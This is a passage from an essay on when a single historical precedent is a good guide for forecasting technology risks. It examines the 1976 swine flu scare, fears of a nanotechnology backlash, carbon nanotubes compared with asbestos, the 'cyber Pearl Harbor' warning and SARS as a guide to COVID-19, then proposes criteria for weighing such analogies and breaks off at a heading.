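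On climate technology, the groups erred in the opposite direction, expecting more progress than occurred. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. The groups also expected machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture at least 30 times as much as they actually did. Neither a general rule that forecasters overestimate new technology nor one that they underestimate it would have held for both subjects.

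Individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The institute attributes this partly to the questions, many of which concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule.

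Accuracy on the 38 questions was almost unrelated to people's estimates of the risk of catastrophe by 2100. The resolved questions had the earliest deadlines, so this result may change as later questions come due, starting in 2030.

### Have reviewers scored precedent arguments separately?

No study appears to have collected precedent arguments from past technology debates, scored them against what happened and compared the scores with a base rate. Mullins's team recorded whether a forecast came from trends, models, scenarios or experts, but had no category for analogy. Hansen and colleagues sorted warnings by whether the danger was real and did not consider what arguments people had used to support the warnings.

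The closest work is on world politics. In *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*, Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues trained a program on 200 examples to recognize explanations that used a comparison class. The program relied on words such as "year", "last", "average" and "data". Among 485 online workers in a 2019 tournament, those whose explanations scored higher were more accurate, with a correlation of 0.18. In Mellers and colleagues' earlier tournament, the correlation was 0.32, based on 69,263 forecasts.

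A correlation of 0.32 accounts for about a tenth of the variation in accuracy. Longer explanations also scored higher for comparison classes, though length predicted accuracy less well than those scores did. In the tournament's fourth year, the program's scores had a correlation of 0.33 with accuracy, against 0.15 for the boxes that forecasters ticked to say they had used a comparison class.

The program can't distinguish a precedent from a base rate. The paper gives an example of the outside view from a question about whether North Korea would launch a medium-range or longer-range missile in the summer of 2019. The forecaster wrote that the last known launch had been in 2017. This could be the start of a frequency estimate, but it mentions only one past event, and an argument from a single famous case would probably contain many of the same words.

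Human readers could separate old claims that relied on one named case from those based on a class of cases. If the first kind came true 40% of the time and the second 50%, a study would need nearly 400 claims of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Mullins's team verified about 400 claims in total.

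## Five past debates that turned on one precedent

Nobody has done such a study, so the evidence on precedent arguments in technology policy has to come from individual debates. In each of the five below, people relied heavily on one past case, and enough has happened since to compare at least part of their forecast with the outcome. All five debates are famous, so the share of forecasts that came true does not measure how often precedents work. The debates are more useful for checking what people could have known at the time, though few produced numbers recorded before the outcome.

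### Swine flu in 1976 and the pandemic of 1918

In January 1976 an army recruit at Fort Dix, New Jersey, fell ill, went on an overnight hike anyway and died. The federal Center for Disease Control (CDC) found that he had swine flu, which had circulated among people for about a decade after the First World War and then almost only among pigs. Thirteen men had fallen sick with it, and blood tests suggested that up to 500 recruits had caught it from one another. Experts believed that a virus of this type had caused the 1918 pandemic, which killed half a million Americans. Hardly anyone under 50 had antibodies to swine flu.

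Neustadt and Fineberg (1978) reconstructed what followed in *The Swine Flu Affair*, which the next health secretary had requested. On 10 March a committee of outside experts met at the CDC. Most members later said they had privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2% and 20%, but they did not tell one another their estimates. Nobody expected an exact repeat of 1918, because antibiotics could now treat the bacterial pneumonia that had killed many of the victims.

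The forecast became more alarming as it moved up the government. On 13 March, a memo by CDC's director, David Sencer, described a "strong possibility" of widespread swine flu and related the virus to the 1918 virus, which had killed 450,000 Americans. Two days later the health secretary, David Mathews, told the budget director of projections that "this virus will kill one million Americans in 1976". Mathews had roughly doubled the 1918 death toll, in line with the doubling of the population since then.

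His figure was based on the assumption that the virus would spread and be as deadly as in 1918, but both were uncertain. If each had a 2% chance, the chance of both would be 0.04%, and even at 20% each it would be only 4%. On 24 March President Ford announced a programme to vaccinate the whole country.

A base rate was available. In *Influenza Pandemic Periodicity, Virus Recycling, and the Art of Risk Assessment* (2006), Walter Dowdle, who ran CDC's flu laboratory in 1976, counted four recognized pandemics since 1890 (1890, 1918, 1957 and 1968). That implies a chance of a little under 5% a year, and none of the others was a catastrophe on the scale of 1918.

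Many experts saw a regular cycle instead. On 13 February the virologist Edwin Kilbourne had written in the New York Times that pandemics came every eleven years, in 1946, 1957 and 1968, and that the next was due soon. Virologists later decided that the flu of 1946–47 was a variant of an existing strain, which left only one eleven-year gap, from 1957 to 1968. The next pandemic came in 2009, apart from a mild one in 1977 caused by a strain that had probably escaped from a laboratory.

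As Sencer remembered it, one member at the March meeting also argued that a pandemic had followed every time a new strain appeared. The cases behind this apparent base rate were selected on the outcome. Scientists had discovered the strains of 1957 and 1968 because they were already causing epidemics in East Asia. If other new strains had infected a few hundred people and died out, probably nobody would have noticed.

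According to Dowdle, 15 scientists took part in April and May in a Delphi exercise, which collects expert judgments systematically to limit bias. The president had already committed himself when they put the chance of further swine flu outbreaks at 10% and said they thought any epidemic would be more like 1957 or 1968 than 1918.

The virus never spread beyond Fort Dix. Vaccination started on 1 October and reached more than 40 million people in ten weeks. Officials suspended it on 16 December because more recipients than expected were developing Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis. The excess was about one case per 100,000 people vaccinated, according to *Vaccine Hesitancy*, a review of the history of doubts about vaccines. The vaccine cannot have made the virus disappear, because no cases were found anywhere in the world in the six months before that summer's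 argument over funding the manufacturers' insurance.

If Mathews's "will" meant 100%, his forecast scores 1.00, the worst possible Brier score. The Delphi panel's 10% scores 0.01, and any estimate between 2% and 20% scores 0.04 or less. One outcome is weak evidence of how good a forecast was, but everything known in March supported a probability well below 100%.

Parts of a decision can be sound even when the forecast behind it is wrong. In *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (2006), Sencer and his colleague Donald Millar argued that officials should err towards overreaction when lives are at stake, and that $137 million was small compared with the cost of a pandemic. A 10% risk could well have justified making the vaccine.

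The case for making the vaccine did not automatically justify injecting it. Russell Alexander, a committee member, asked in March what evidence would make the government stop at a stockpile, and nobody answered him. CDC's staff had a serious reason not to wait, because immunity takes two weeks to develop and air travellers could spread flu faster than that. But a stated probability would at least have given officials something to revise during the six months when no new cases appeared.

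### Nanotechnology as the next genetically modified food

Nanotechnology makes materials and devices with features smaller than about 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre). In April 2003 a committee of the U.S. House of Representatives held a hearing on its effects on society. Vicki Colvin, a chemist who directed a nanotechnology centre at Rice University, warned that it could follow the "wow-to-yuck" path of genetically modified crops, which had begun with great promise before campaigners turned the public against them and cost the industry billions in lost revenue. She thought this could happen even if nanotechnology harmed nobody.

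Two other witnesses used the precedent differently. The political scientist Langdon Winner thought that GM companies had created distrust by ignoring the public, and he wanted panels of ordinary citizens to examine nanotechnology early. The inventor Ray Kurzweil said that none of the dire warnings about GM organisms had come true. He believed the same people were now raising the alarm about nanotechnology, and argued that existing rules could handle its near-term uses.

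The comparison between nanotechnology and GM food spread. In September 2004 the British think tank Demos warned companies that they had not learned the lessons of GM food, as Stephen Pincock reported in *Avoiding a nanotech backlash*. In April 2008 David Rejeski, director of the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies, told a Senate subcommittee that consumers might one day look for a "No-Nano" label.

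The philosopher Ronald Sandler and his colleague William Kay argued that comparing nanotechnology to GMOs exaggerated the chance of a backlash, according to a summary in the Foresight Institute's *Nanotech issues not like GMO controversy*.

Nobody seems to have listed new technologies and counted how many the public rejected. The two cases in Colvin's testimony ended differently. Her other example, the Human Genome Project, spent up to 5% of its budget studying ethical and social questions and met little opposition. A longer list including lasers, mobile phones and medical scanners would probably have shown a rejection rate well below half.

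By 2011 the expected backlash against nanotechnology had not come. *Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions and Communication* (Pidgeon, Harthorn and Satterfield, 2011) describes a review of 22 studies from North America, Europe and Japan. More than half of respondents said they knew nothing at all about nanotechnology. In seven of the nine surveys that compared risks with benefits, perceived benefits outweighed perceived risks, though on average 44% of respondents were unsure. Newspapers had published little about the risks, and most of those raising them were scientists. In a presentation, Harthorn (2018) described public acceptance as stable over time but conditional.

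Interviews and discussion groups suggested that this was because people who had never heard of nanotechnology tended to judge it as they judged new technology in general, which they thought usually did good. In effect, they took an outside view, which predicted their later opinions better than the GM precedent did. However, some groups still doubted that governments and companies would look after the public's interests, and people were more sensitive about nanotechnology in food than in other products.

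The forecast of a backlash may have helped to prevent one. Promoters of the American nanotechnology programme hoped that social scientists would help forestall public resistance, according to Physics Today's *The larger world of nano*. Campaign groups also stayed in the discussion, which they had not done with biotechnology. But public outreach is unlikely to explain the calm, since half the public had never heard of nanotechnology. Colvin had warned of a backlash only if companies handled the concerns badly, so the quiet outcome does not strictly refute her, though it does count against anyone who treated a backlash as likely.

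### Carbon nanotubes as the next asbestos

In the same testimony, Colvin mentioned asbestos as a material whose unforeseen health effects had ruined an industry. This precedent applied mainly to carbon nanotubes, which are tiny cylinders of carbon atoms. Multi-walled nanotubes, which have several cylinders one inside another, are strong and light, and some are long, thin and stiff like asbestos fibres.

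Toxicologists already had a detailed account of how asbestos causes disease:

1. A fibre thinner than about 3 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) can travel deep into the lung.
2. Immune cells called macrophages try to swallow it and carry it away. If the fibre is much longer than the cell, the cell cannot close around it and leaks chemicals that damage the tissue nearby.
3. If the fibre does not dissolve or break, it stays in the body for years and keeps causing inflammation.
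4. Some fibres reach the lining of the lung and lodge there. Over decades the damage can produce mesothelioma, a cancer of that lining.

The account made width, length and durability the important properties, and researchers can measure all three before anyone falls ill.

Other fibres could also have served as a comparison. In 2001 the International Agency for Research on Cancer, part of the World Health Organization, had reviewed man-made mineral fibres. It judged heat-resistant ceramic fibres possibly carcinogenic to humans but could not classify ordinary insulation wool, which dissolves faster in the lung. The base rate of harm for all fibres would have been moderate, and durability helped to explain which ones were dangerous.

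In May 2008 Poland, Duffin, Kinloch and colleagues published a test of the comparison, *Carbon nanotubes introduced into the abdominal cavity of mice show asbestos-like pathogenicity*. They injected mice with long or short nanotubes, or with long or short asbestos fibres. The long nanotubes and long asbestos fibres quickly caused inflammation and lesions of the kind that form when the body tries to wall off an irritant. According to Science News' *Asbestos-like nanotubes*, short asbestos fibres and short or tangled nanotubes did not.

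In a statement from the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies, Andrew Maynard, one of the researchers, warned against getting nanotubes wrong "as we did with asbestos". However, the experiment was a small pilot that bypassed the lungs. It did not show that airborne nanotubes would reach the lining of the lung, or that the lesions would become cancer.

In 2009, James Bonner's group in North Carolina found that nanotubes inhaled by mice reached the site where mesothelioma starts. Bonner told Chemistry World that his group had no evidence of cancer and did not yet know whether nanotubes would behave like asbestos.

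In 2014 IARC classified MWNT-7, a long, stiff carbon nanotube, as possibly carcinogenic to humans. It left other nanotubes unclassified because the evidence was inadequate. In 2016 Japanese researchers reported that rats that breathed MWNT-7 for two years developed lung cancer but not mesothelioma. Asbestos causes both diseases, so the result supported part of the comparison with asbestos.

European regulators went further and classified a wider group of multi-walled tubes as a presumed human carcinogen when inhaled. The risk committee of the EU's chemicals agency had adopted an opinion on the group in March 2022. The entry in the Council of the European Union text covers tubes at least 5 micrometres long and between 30 nanometres and 3 micrometres wide. The classification took effect on 1 May 2026, according to the Nanotechnology Industries Association.

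Manufacturers objected. The Japanese industry group NBCI (2022) wanted regulators to classify only MWNT-7, as IARC had done, and to put it in a weaker category. Another business group, JBCE, added that the chemistry of nanotubes is completely different from that of asbestos. According to the toxicologists, chemistry matters largely because it affects how long a fibre lasts in the body, so JBCE's objection is strong only for nanotubes that break down quickly.

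Other evidence suggests that the asbestos comparison may have made some nanotubes look too safe. Saleh and colleagues put three materials into rats' windpipes in 2020: a long, rigid nanotube, a short, thin one about a micrometre long, and a type of asbestos. The short nanotube caused the most tumours. The French institute INRS studied short, thin tubes outside the proposed European class, and its findings led it to question whether nanotubes should be sorted into separate categories, according to PEROSH's *INRS studied the potential toxicity of multi-walled carbon nanotubes*. Perhaps short nanotubes do harm in another way, or putting them straight into the windpipe exaggerates their effect.

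Whether nanotubes will cause mesothelioma in people is still unknown. The disease takes 30 to 40 years to appear, so workers who developed it from inhaling nanotubes in 2008 would mostly fall ill after 2038. The number of cases will also depend on exposure. Nanotube production has been a tiny fraction of asbestos production, which peaked in the 1970s at several million tonnes a year, and the people who handled asbestos often had little protection.

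### One technology, two precedents

Colvin used both precedents in the same testimony, and their records differ in large part because of what people could test. The asbestos comparison came with a shared mechanism that researchers could look for in nanotubes before they knew the outcome. If the long nanotubes in Poland and colleagues' experiment had caused no lesions, or if the short ones had caused as many, the comparison would have looked much weaker. The mechanism also limited the forecast to long, durable nanotubes rather than all of nanotechnology.

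The comparison between nanotechnology and GM rested mostly on surface similarities. Both technologies were new, invisible to the naked eye and easy to describe as meddling with nature. Pidgeon and colleagues describe a possible mechanism, in which public fear grows when alarming events, heavy news coverage, failures by regulators or companies, distrust and blame come together. GM food reached British shoppers soon after ministers who had assured them that beef was safe admitted that mad cow disease had probably infected people. Nanotechnology had no comparable scandal, and few people knew they were buying it.

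Someone who checked for those causes in 2004 would have found most of them missing and lowered the forecast. The check would have been less decisive than the one on mice, because a scandal could still have happened later and nobody can run a controlled experiment on a scandal.

If the mechanism thought to link two cases survives a test, that is a reason to assume a higher correlation between them. With the same invented base rate of 20%, one bad precedent raises the forecast to 28% if the correlation is 0.1 and to 76% if it is 0.7. The asbestos experiment could justify a large increase only for the question it addressed, whether long nanotubes are harmful inside the body. It provided no evidence about how many people would breathe them in or how governments would react, but campaigners who called nanotubes "the next asbestos" often meant all of these at once.

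### The cyber Pearl Harbor

Japanese aircraft attacked the American fleet at Pearl Harbor without warning on 7 December 1941 and killed about 2,400 Americans. The security analyst Winn Schwartau warned Congress of an "electronic Pearl Harbor" in 1991, according to Wikipedia's *Winn Schwartau*. The director of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), John Deutch, used the phrase in June 1996, and the deputy attorney general, Jamie Gorelick, repeated the theme a month later, according to Techdirt's *The Politicians Who Cried 'Cyber Pearl Harbor' Wolf*.

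Leon Panetta made the Pearl Harbor comparison most prominently. As CIA director, he told senators that the next Pearl Harbor could well be a cyberattack that crippled the electricity grid and the security and financial systems, according to *Is Cyberattack the Next Pearl Harbor?*, a law journal article. In October 2012, as defence secretary, he described an attack that would cause physical destruction and loss of life, The Christian Science Monitor reported.

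Sean Lawson and Michael Middleton traced the analogy from 1991 to 2016 in *Cyber Pearl Harbor* (2019). They found that its meaning, an attack with catastrophic physical effects, hardly changed. Officials drove the warnings, often without naming an attacker or offering evidence, and journalists repeated them uncritically.

The stable meaning describes the event reasonably well, but nobody can score Panetta's warning, because he gave neither a deadline nor a probability.

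By 2012, foreign attackers had surprised the United States at home on that scale twice in 71 years, at Pearl Harbor in 1941 and on 11 September 2001. That gives a rough base rate of about 2.8% a year, or a 25% chance over a decade. The rate is probably too high for a cyberattack, because the count includes Pearl Harbor, the case that inspired the category, and neither attack used computers to do the damage. The risk was still worth preparing for, but the next ten years would probably pass without such an attack.

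Several later events have some of the features Panetta described:

- In December 2015 hackers cut the power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine for up to six hours. They had attacked critical infrastructure, but engineers restored the supply the same day.
- In June 2017 Russian military hackers released NotPetya, malicious software that spread from Ukraine to companies around the world. The White House estimated the damage at $10 billion, which was enormous, but almost all of it was to data and business.
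- In 2020 investigators found that Russian spies had entered American government networks through an update to software from the company SolarWinds. It was a surprise and a serious intelligence loss, but the spies stole information and did not destroy anything on a large scale.
- In May 2021 criminals locked up the business computers of Colonial Pipeline, which carries nearly half the fuel used on the American east coast. The company shut the pipeline for about six days as a precaution, and drivers queued for petrol.

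People disagree about whether such events count. None fits the meaning Lawson and Middleton found, because none caused mass death or lasting physical destruction in the United States. NotPetya could count if the standard is economic loss, and SolarWinds could count if it is surprise. But if people choose the standard after the event, they can treat almost any serious attack as confirming the forecast.

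Others still expect the original scenario. *Understanding Cyber Conflict* (Perkovich and Levite, 2017) includes a chapter arguing that a digital Pearl Harbor makes sense and is possible, and Panetta has renewed his warning. The CyberWire's *Bye bye, cyber Pearl Harbor* (2021) accepts that such an attack was plausible in the 1990s, when engineers designed industrial control systems with little thought for security, but doubts that the term is still relevant.

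If the risk of such an attack had been 10% a year since 1991, the chance of getting through 35 years without one would be about 2.5%. At 2% a year it would be about 49%. The record is therefore strong evidence that an attack was not as imminent as the warnings suggested, but very weak evidence that one will never happen. Better defences may also have lowered the risk, so this could partly be another warning that people acted on.

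Critics also say that the analogy led people to expect the wrong kind of attack. Lawson and Middleton report that many writers complain officials were watching for a sudden, destructive blow when Russia used hacked e-mails and online propaganda to interfere in the 2016 presidential election. The precedent suggested an attacker who wants to knock out the country's defences in one morning, but the actual attackers mostly wanted secrets, money or political influence and had good reason to avoid provoking a war.

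### SARS as a guide to COVID-19

In late December 2019, Chinese authorities reported a cluster of unexplained pneumonia cases in Wuhan. Within two weeks scientists had identified the cause as a new coronavirus, closely related to the one that causes severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS). SARS had infected about 8,100 people in 2002 and 2003 and killed 774 of them. Health workers found people with symptoms, isolated them and traced their contacts, and by July 2003 the WHO could announce that the outbreak was over.

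SARS was the obvious precedent for COVID-19, and governments and health agencies adopted the methods that had been used against SARS. On 20 January 2020 China put the new disease under its strictest category of control, as it had done with SARS. The United States started screening air passengers from Wuhan for fever and other symptoms. In late February a joint mission from the WHO and China concluded that infection without symptoms was relatively rare and did not seem to be a major driver of the epidemic.

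SARS was a good reason to think a new coronavirus could be a serious threat. Like SARS, COVID-19 caused severe pneumonia, spread in hospitals and infected many hospital staff. It was much less deadly per patient, killing about 1% of infected people or fewer in 2020, against nearly 10% of known SARS patients. But it infected far more people, and the WHO estimated nearly 15 million excess deaths worldwide in 2020 and 2021. People who concluded from SARS only that the new disease might be dangerous judged the threat much better than those who compared it with ordinary winter flu.

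The SARS precedent was also a good guide to the value of acting early. Taiwan, which SARS had hit badly, began inspecting passengers on flights from Wuhan on 31 December 2019, before anyone had identified the virus. It recorded only seven COVID-19 deaths in 2020. Lai and colleagues estimated from a model that acting a week earlier would have cut cases in China by 66%, and three weeks earlier by 95%. Delay is harmful with any fast-spreading infection, so SARS was not the only source of this lesson, but places with experience of SARS had plans and staff ready.

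The precedent failed to predict whether isolating people with symptoms would contain the disease. In 2004, Christophe Fraser and colleagues published a way to predict when isolation works, based on how many people each patient infects and the share of those infections that happen before the patient has symptoms, or without any. They put that share below 11% for SARS. If each SARS patient would otherwise infect three others, isolating everyone as soon as symptoms start cuts that to an average of at most 0.33, and the outbreak dies out. SARS patients were most infectious about ten days into the illness, so even isolating them a few days late did little harm.

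COVID-19 was different in this respect. In April 2020, Xi He and colleagues estimated that 44% of infections happened before the first patient felt ill. If each patient would otherwise infect 2.5 people, perfect isolation at the first symptom still leaves 0.44 × 2.5, or 1.1, new infections per patient, so the epidemic keeps growing. Real isolation was much slower and less complete. American airport staff screened about 766,000 travellers for symptoms between January and September 2020 and found nine cases.

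China, Taiwan and New Zealand contained the virus for long periods, but they relied on measures that also applied to people who felt well, such as quarantine for all arrivals or for contacts, mass testing and lockdowns.

Some warning signs were available in time. On 19 February 2020 Chinese researchers reported that patients had a great deal of virus in their noses soon after symptoms began, a pattern closer to influenza than to SARS. In early March, Annelies Wilder-Smith and two colleagues asked in *The Lancet Infectious Diseases* whether the SARS measures could contain the new disease, listing differences between the two in transmissibility, infectious period, severity and extent of spread. They also argued that the measures would be worth using even if containment failed, because lowering the epidemic's peak would still help.

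Earlier evidence was less clear. In January, German doctors described a visitor who seemed to have infected colleagues while she was well, but she turned out to have had mild symptoms, which made the report easy to dismiss.

A base rate would have helped forecasters only if they had chosen the right reference class. Before Covid-19, SARS and MERS, which appeared in the Middle East in 2012, were the two new coronaviruses that had caused outbreaks in people since 2000. Neither became a pandemic, so a forecaster using that class would have been as mistaken as one using SARS alone. The flu pandemics of 1957, 1968 and 2009 were a better guide once Covid-19 was spreading in several countries, and nobody had contained any of them.

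Even a broad class of precedents could be misleading. On 28 January Anthony Fauci, the leading American government expert on infectious diseases, said that people without symptoms had never driven an outbreak of any respiratory virus. Yet Fraser and colleagues had estimated that 30% to 50% of influenza infections came from people who had not yet developed symptoms or never did. The important question was when patients became infectious, and early data on the new virus were the best guide to the answer.

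### The five debates compared

The table separates the two parts of the SARS argument because they had different results.

| Debate | Forecast from the precedent | Base rate available at the time | What happened | Closer forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swine flu in 1976, from the 1918 pandemic | A million American deaths | Four pandemics in 87 years, one of them catastrophic | No spread beyond Fort Dix | Base rate |
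| Nanotechnology, from GM food | A public backlash | Nobody had compiled one; known examples pointed both ways | Low awareness and mostly favourable opinion, with doubts about food | No backlash, though the warning may have had some effect |
| Carbon nanotubes, from asbestos | Long, durable nanotubes cause similar disease | Mixed results for man-made fibres, partly depending on durability | Tumours in rodents, including from some short nanotubes; human outcome unknown | Precedent on the hazard in animals; undecided for people |
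| Cyberattack, from Pearl Harbor | A surprise attack with mass destruction and death | Two surprise attacks of that scale in 71 years, neither by computer | Costly attacks, none of that kind | Base rate so far |
| COVID-19 from SARS: severity and speed | A dangerous disease that punishes delay | Two earlier coronavirus outbreaks, both severe | Millions of deaths; early action saved many lives | Precedent, though it overstated the risk to each patient |
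| COVID-19 from SARS: containment | Isolating people with symptoms ends the outbreak | No pandemic from two new coronaviruses; no containment of three flu pandemics | A pandemic | The flu class |

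## Criteria for trusting a single precedent

Before they knew the outcome, people in these debates could have checked much of what separated the good precedents from the bad ones. Six questions cover those checks. Most are about the precedent itself, one is about the base rate it has to beat, and one is about the wording of the forecast.

### Has anyone tested a shared mechanism?

A past case is a guide to a new one only if the same causes operate in both. The best evidence that they do is a test that could have shown the comparison to be wrong, done before anyone knew the outcome. The 2008 mouse experiment on carbon nanotubes was such a test.

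In *Analogy* (2011), a draft chapter, the philosopher John Norton contrasts formal and material approaches to reasoning by analogy. A formal approach looks for general rules, such as counting shared features. Norton takes the material approach, in which facts about the particular subject decide whether the inference is sound.

A plausible mechanism justifies trusting a precedent only if there is evidence that it operates in the new case. The SARS precedent seemed to have a plausible mechanism in January 2020, but nobody had yet measured when patients with the new disease became infectious.

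### Did someone choose the case for how it ended?

Green and Armstrong suspect that people who forecast without a fixed procedure stop looking once they find one analogy that supports their view. Mumford argues in *Parallels, prescience and the past* that politicians have increasingly picked analogies to serve an ideology since the start of the "War on Terror". Even people with no such motive tend to recall recent events and failures, according to research that Blair and colleagues cite.

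A reader can ask which other cases the speaker considered, and whether the speaker would have mentioned this one if it had ended differently. If not, the reader can correct for this selection by looking up every case that fits the same description.

A long list of precedents can also be biased by the cases it leaves out. Harvard Kennedy School's magazine describes a study by the political scientist Graham Allison of 16 cases in which the balance of power between two rivals shifted suddenly. Twelve of them (75%) ended in war. But rivalries that faded quietly are easier to overlook, and if the researchers missed 12 of those, the true share would be 43%.

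### Do several cases agree?

In the private-equity study by Lovallo and colleagues, using a class of cases led to better decisions than using a few familiar ones. With the earlier invented figures of a 20% base rate and a 0.3 correlation, the weighting formula gives a forecast of 44% after one disaster, 57% after two and 65% after three. One disaster and one safe ending give only 34%, so a single contrary case lowers the forecast considerably.

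The cases also have to be separate. If one government copied another's policy, the two results are little better than one.

Past cases can support one part of a forecast but not another. Neustadt and Fineberg point out in *Reflections*, a chapter of their swine flu study, that the experts had observations from only three pandemic years, 1918, 1957 and 1968. A new strain spread around the world in all three, but only the 1918 strain killed on the scale that the health secretary predicted.

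### Is the base rate thin, or older than a structural break?

A good precedent deserves more weight when the base rate is weak. In *The Outside View*, the investment writer Michael Mauboussin gives an example from horse racing. To win the American Triple Crown, a horse must win three particular races in one season. Before 1950, nearly 90% of the horses that attempted to complete it succeeded, but only three of the next twenty did. Mauboussin suggests that better breeding and larger fields made it harder. The old rate would have badly misled anyone betting on a later horse.

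If the world has changed so much that the base rate is useless, any single case from before the change, such as a famous winner from the 1940s, is useless too, unless the mechanism behind it still operates. People who dismiss past frequencies because the world has changed often overlook this when they cite a favourite precedent.

People can state a probability even without a reference class. Mellers and colleagues recommend Bayesian methods, in which forecasters express their beliefs as probabilities given the available evidence. The precedent is then one piece of evidence among others.

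### Does the argument name an event and a date?

In *Bringing probability judgments into policy debates via forecasting tournaments*, Tetlock, Mellers and Scoblic (2017) recommend tournaments partly because participants have to give numerical probabilities for specific events. If someone uses a precedent to make a prediction without giving a date, nobody can find out how good a guide the precedent was, though giving a date doesn't make it a better one.

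Experts may refuse to estimate probabilities. Neustadt and Fineberg report that David Sencer and Theodore Cooper, the assistant secretary for health, were proud of refusing to put a number on the chance of a swine flu pandemic. Some scientists reasonably worried that precise figures would mislead the public, but the phrase "strong possibility" misled people too. Neustadt and Fineberg valued numbers because people who give different ones have to explain why. If experts won't give numbers, officials can at least agree in advance on an event that would change the policy. In the swine flu case, for example, they could have stockpiled the vaccine and started injections only after a second outbreak of a given size.

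### Are the facts of the precedent settled?

The Foreign Policy Research Institute (FPRI, 2016) warns policymakers that historians rarely agree on a single interpretation of the past and that their views change as evidence emerges. In 1979, a senator told President Carter of rumours that Soviet combat troops were in Cuba, which he said would break agreements made after the 1962 missile crisis. The resulting row helped to sink an arms treaty. Kennedy had asked the Soviets to withdraw the troops in 1962, but they balked and he let the matter drop. According to The New York Review of Books, the troops had almost certainly been there ever since.

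The accepted account of a precedent sometimes takes decades to correct. *Predicting the Past* (Gill, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a historian's conclusion that Britain's First World War debts to the United States effectively ceased to be an issue in 1940. Records from both countries later showed that the debts caused friction for decades after that, and Britain still has not paid them. Britain's National Archives keeps many government files closed for twenty years, so the accepted account of a recent precedent may still change.

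### Turning the answers into a number

Suppose a campaigner says that the regulator will take a newly approved pesticide off the market, as it did a notorious older one.

1. The campaigner agrees on a forecast that can be scored: the regulator will cancel the approval within five years.
2. The regulator cancelled 8 of the last 70 approvals within five years, or 11%. But parliament tightened the law partway through, and since then the regulator has cancelled 5 of 20. The base rate is therefore 25%.
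3. The old pesticide broke down in rivers into a compound that kills fish. Laboratory tests show that the new one does too, so the reader assumes a correlation of 0.3 instead of 0.1.
4. The campaigner chose the old pesticide because it ended badly. The reader therefore looks up every pesticide approved under the new law that leaves the same compound, and finds four, including the notorious one.
5. The regulator cancelled two of the four, an average of 50%.
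6. The notorious pesticide's manufacturer says it stopped selling the product for commercial reasons before the regulator acted. The reader thinks there is an 80% chance that the regulator's account is right.

Four cases with a correlation of 0.3 get a weight of 0.63, so the forecast rises from 25% to 41%. If the manufacturer is right, the regulator cancelled only one of the four. That matches the base rate, so the forecast stays at 25%. Giving the 41% forecast a weight of 80% and the 25% forecast a weight of 20% produces a combined forecast of 38%. Treating the notorious case as if the campaigner had picked it at random would have given 48%.

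The correlation of 0.3 is a guess. At 0.1 the final forecast would be 31%, and at 0.5 it would be 41%. Keeping the correlation at 0.3 but using the old base rate of 11% would have given 33% instead of 38%. In this example, uncertainty about the correlation therefore matters more than the choice between the old and new base rates.

### Neustadt and May's procedure

In *Thinking in Time* (1986), Richard Neustadt and the historian Ernest May designed a procedure for officials who reason from history. The book grew out of their Harvard course, which taught students how to avoid "being led astray by a mistaken analogy", in the words of a historian who later taught it with May.

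*A Framework for Foresight* (Donato, 2024) explains the main steps. Officials first list what they know about the situation, what is unclear and what they presume. When somebody proposes an analogy, they list its similarities to and differences from the present case. May advised them to keep discussing it until they had at least three of each. They can also state the odds they would give on the expected outcome. Finally, they ask "Alexander's question", named after the committee member who asked what evidence would lead officials to stop the swine flu programme.

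These steps partly overlap with the six questions, especially on settled facts and stated odds. They can also show how much a precedent supports. In 1950 President Truman compared North Korea's invasion of the South with the aggression of the 1930s. Neustadt and May accept his decision to repel the invaders. But the League of Nations' failure to stop aggression in the 1930s gave him no reason to go on and try to conquer North Korea, which brought China into the war.

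But the steps do not include finding a base rate, and the lists weight every likeness equally. SARS and COVID-19 would easily have passed May's rule of three, yet one difference, when patients become infectious, determined whether isolating them would work.

An advocate can also use a list of likenesses and differences to support his case. In 1965 Johnson's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, wrote a memo comparing the American position in Vietnam with that of France in 1954. He found many differences and almost no likenesses. France had been defending a colony, for example, and its war was unpopular at home, while Johnson had just won an election by a wide margin. A writer in The New York Review of Books objected that Bundy should have looked at France in 1950 or 1951, before its heaviest losses, and should have asked whether America in 1968 might resemble France in 1954.

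Neustadt and May chose their examples knowing how the decisions had turned out, so the examples cannot show that the procedure improves decisions. The closest test is Green and Armstrong's experiment with structured analogies, in which experts also listed likenesses and differences. Their forecasts were more accurate than those made with unaided judgment, but the experiment did not show whether the lists caused the improvement.

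### Testing claims about the past

Gill and colleagues want historians to test their judgment by making "retrodictions", predictions about what undiscovered or unreleased evidence will show. Historians could include specific predictions in an article, with a confidence level for each, or publish them before visiting an archive. Others could check old claims against newly released files. The most ambitious proposal is a tournament in which the organizers hold recently released documents and participants predict what is in them.

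The proposal could help settle the facts of a precedent and the reasons for its outcome. For example, someone who argues that industry lobbying led a government to drop an old technology rule could predict what the closed files contain. If the files matched the prediction, that would support the explanation of the old case, but it would not show that the same cause is present in the new one.

### Objections to the criteria

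The six questions come from five famous debates containing six forecasts, which is too small a sample to show that the questions work. A question whose answers were as random as coin tosses would still match the results of at least five of the six forecasts about 11% of the time. Someone who tried twenty such questions would have about a 90% chance of finding at least one that fitted that well.

Hindsight makes this worse. We can now easily see that the timing of infectiousness was the part of the SARS mechanism that needed testing, but in January 2020 a careful reader might have concluded that COVID-19 shared that mechanism and trusted the precedent. The other questions have experimental or mathematical support that does not depend on the five debates, but no experiment has tested all six questions together.

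The answers also depend on judgment, since people can disagree about which cases are similar or when historians have settled a fact. An advocate can answer the questions as selectively as Bundy listed his differences. A precedent that passes the checklist may therefore persuade people more than it should. This is the most important objection in practice, and the only good reply is to measure how often independent readers give the same answers.

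### A test that could refute them

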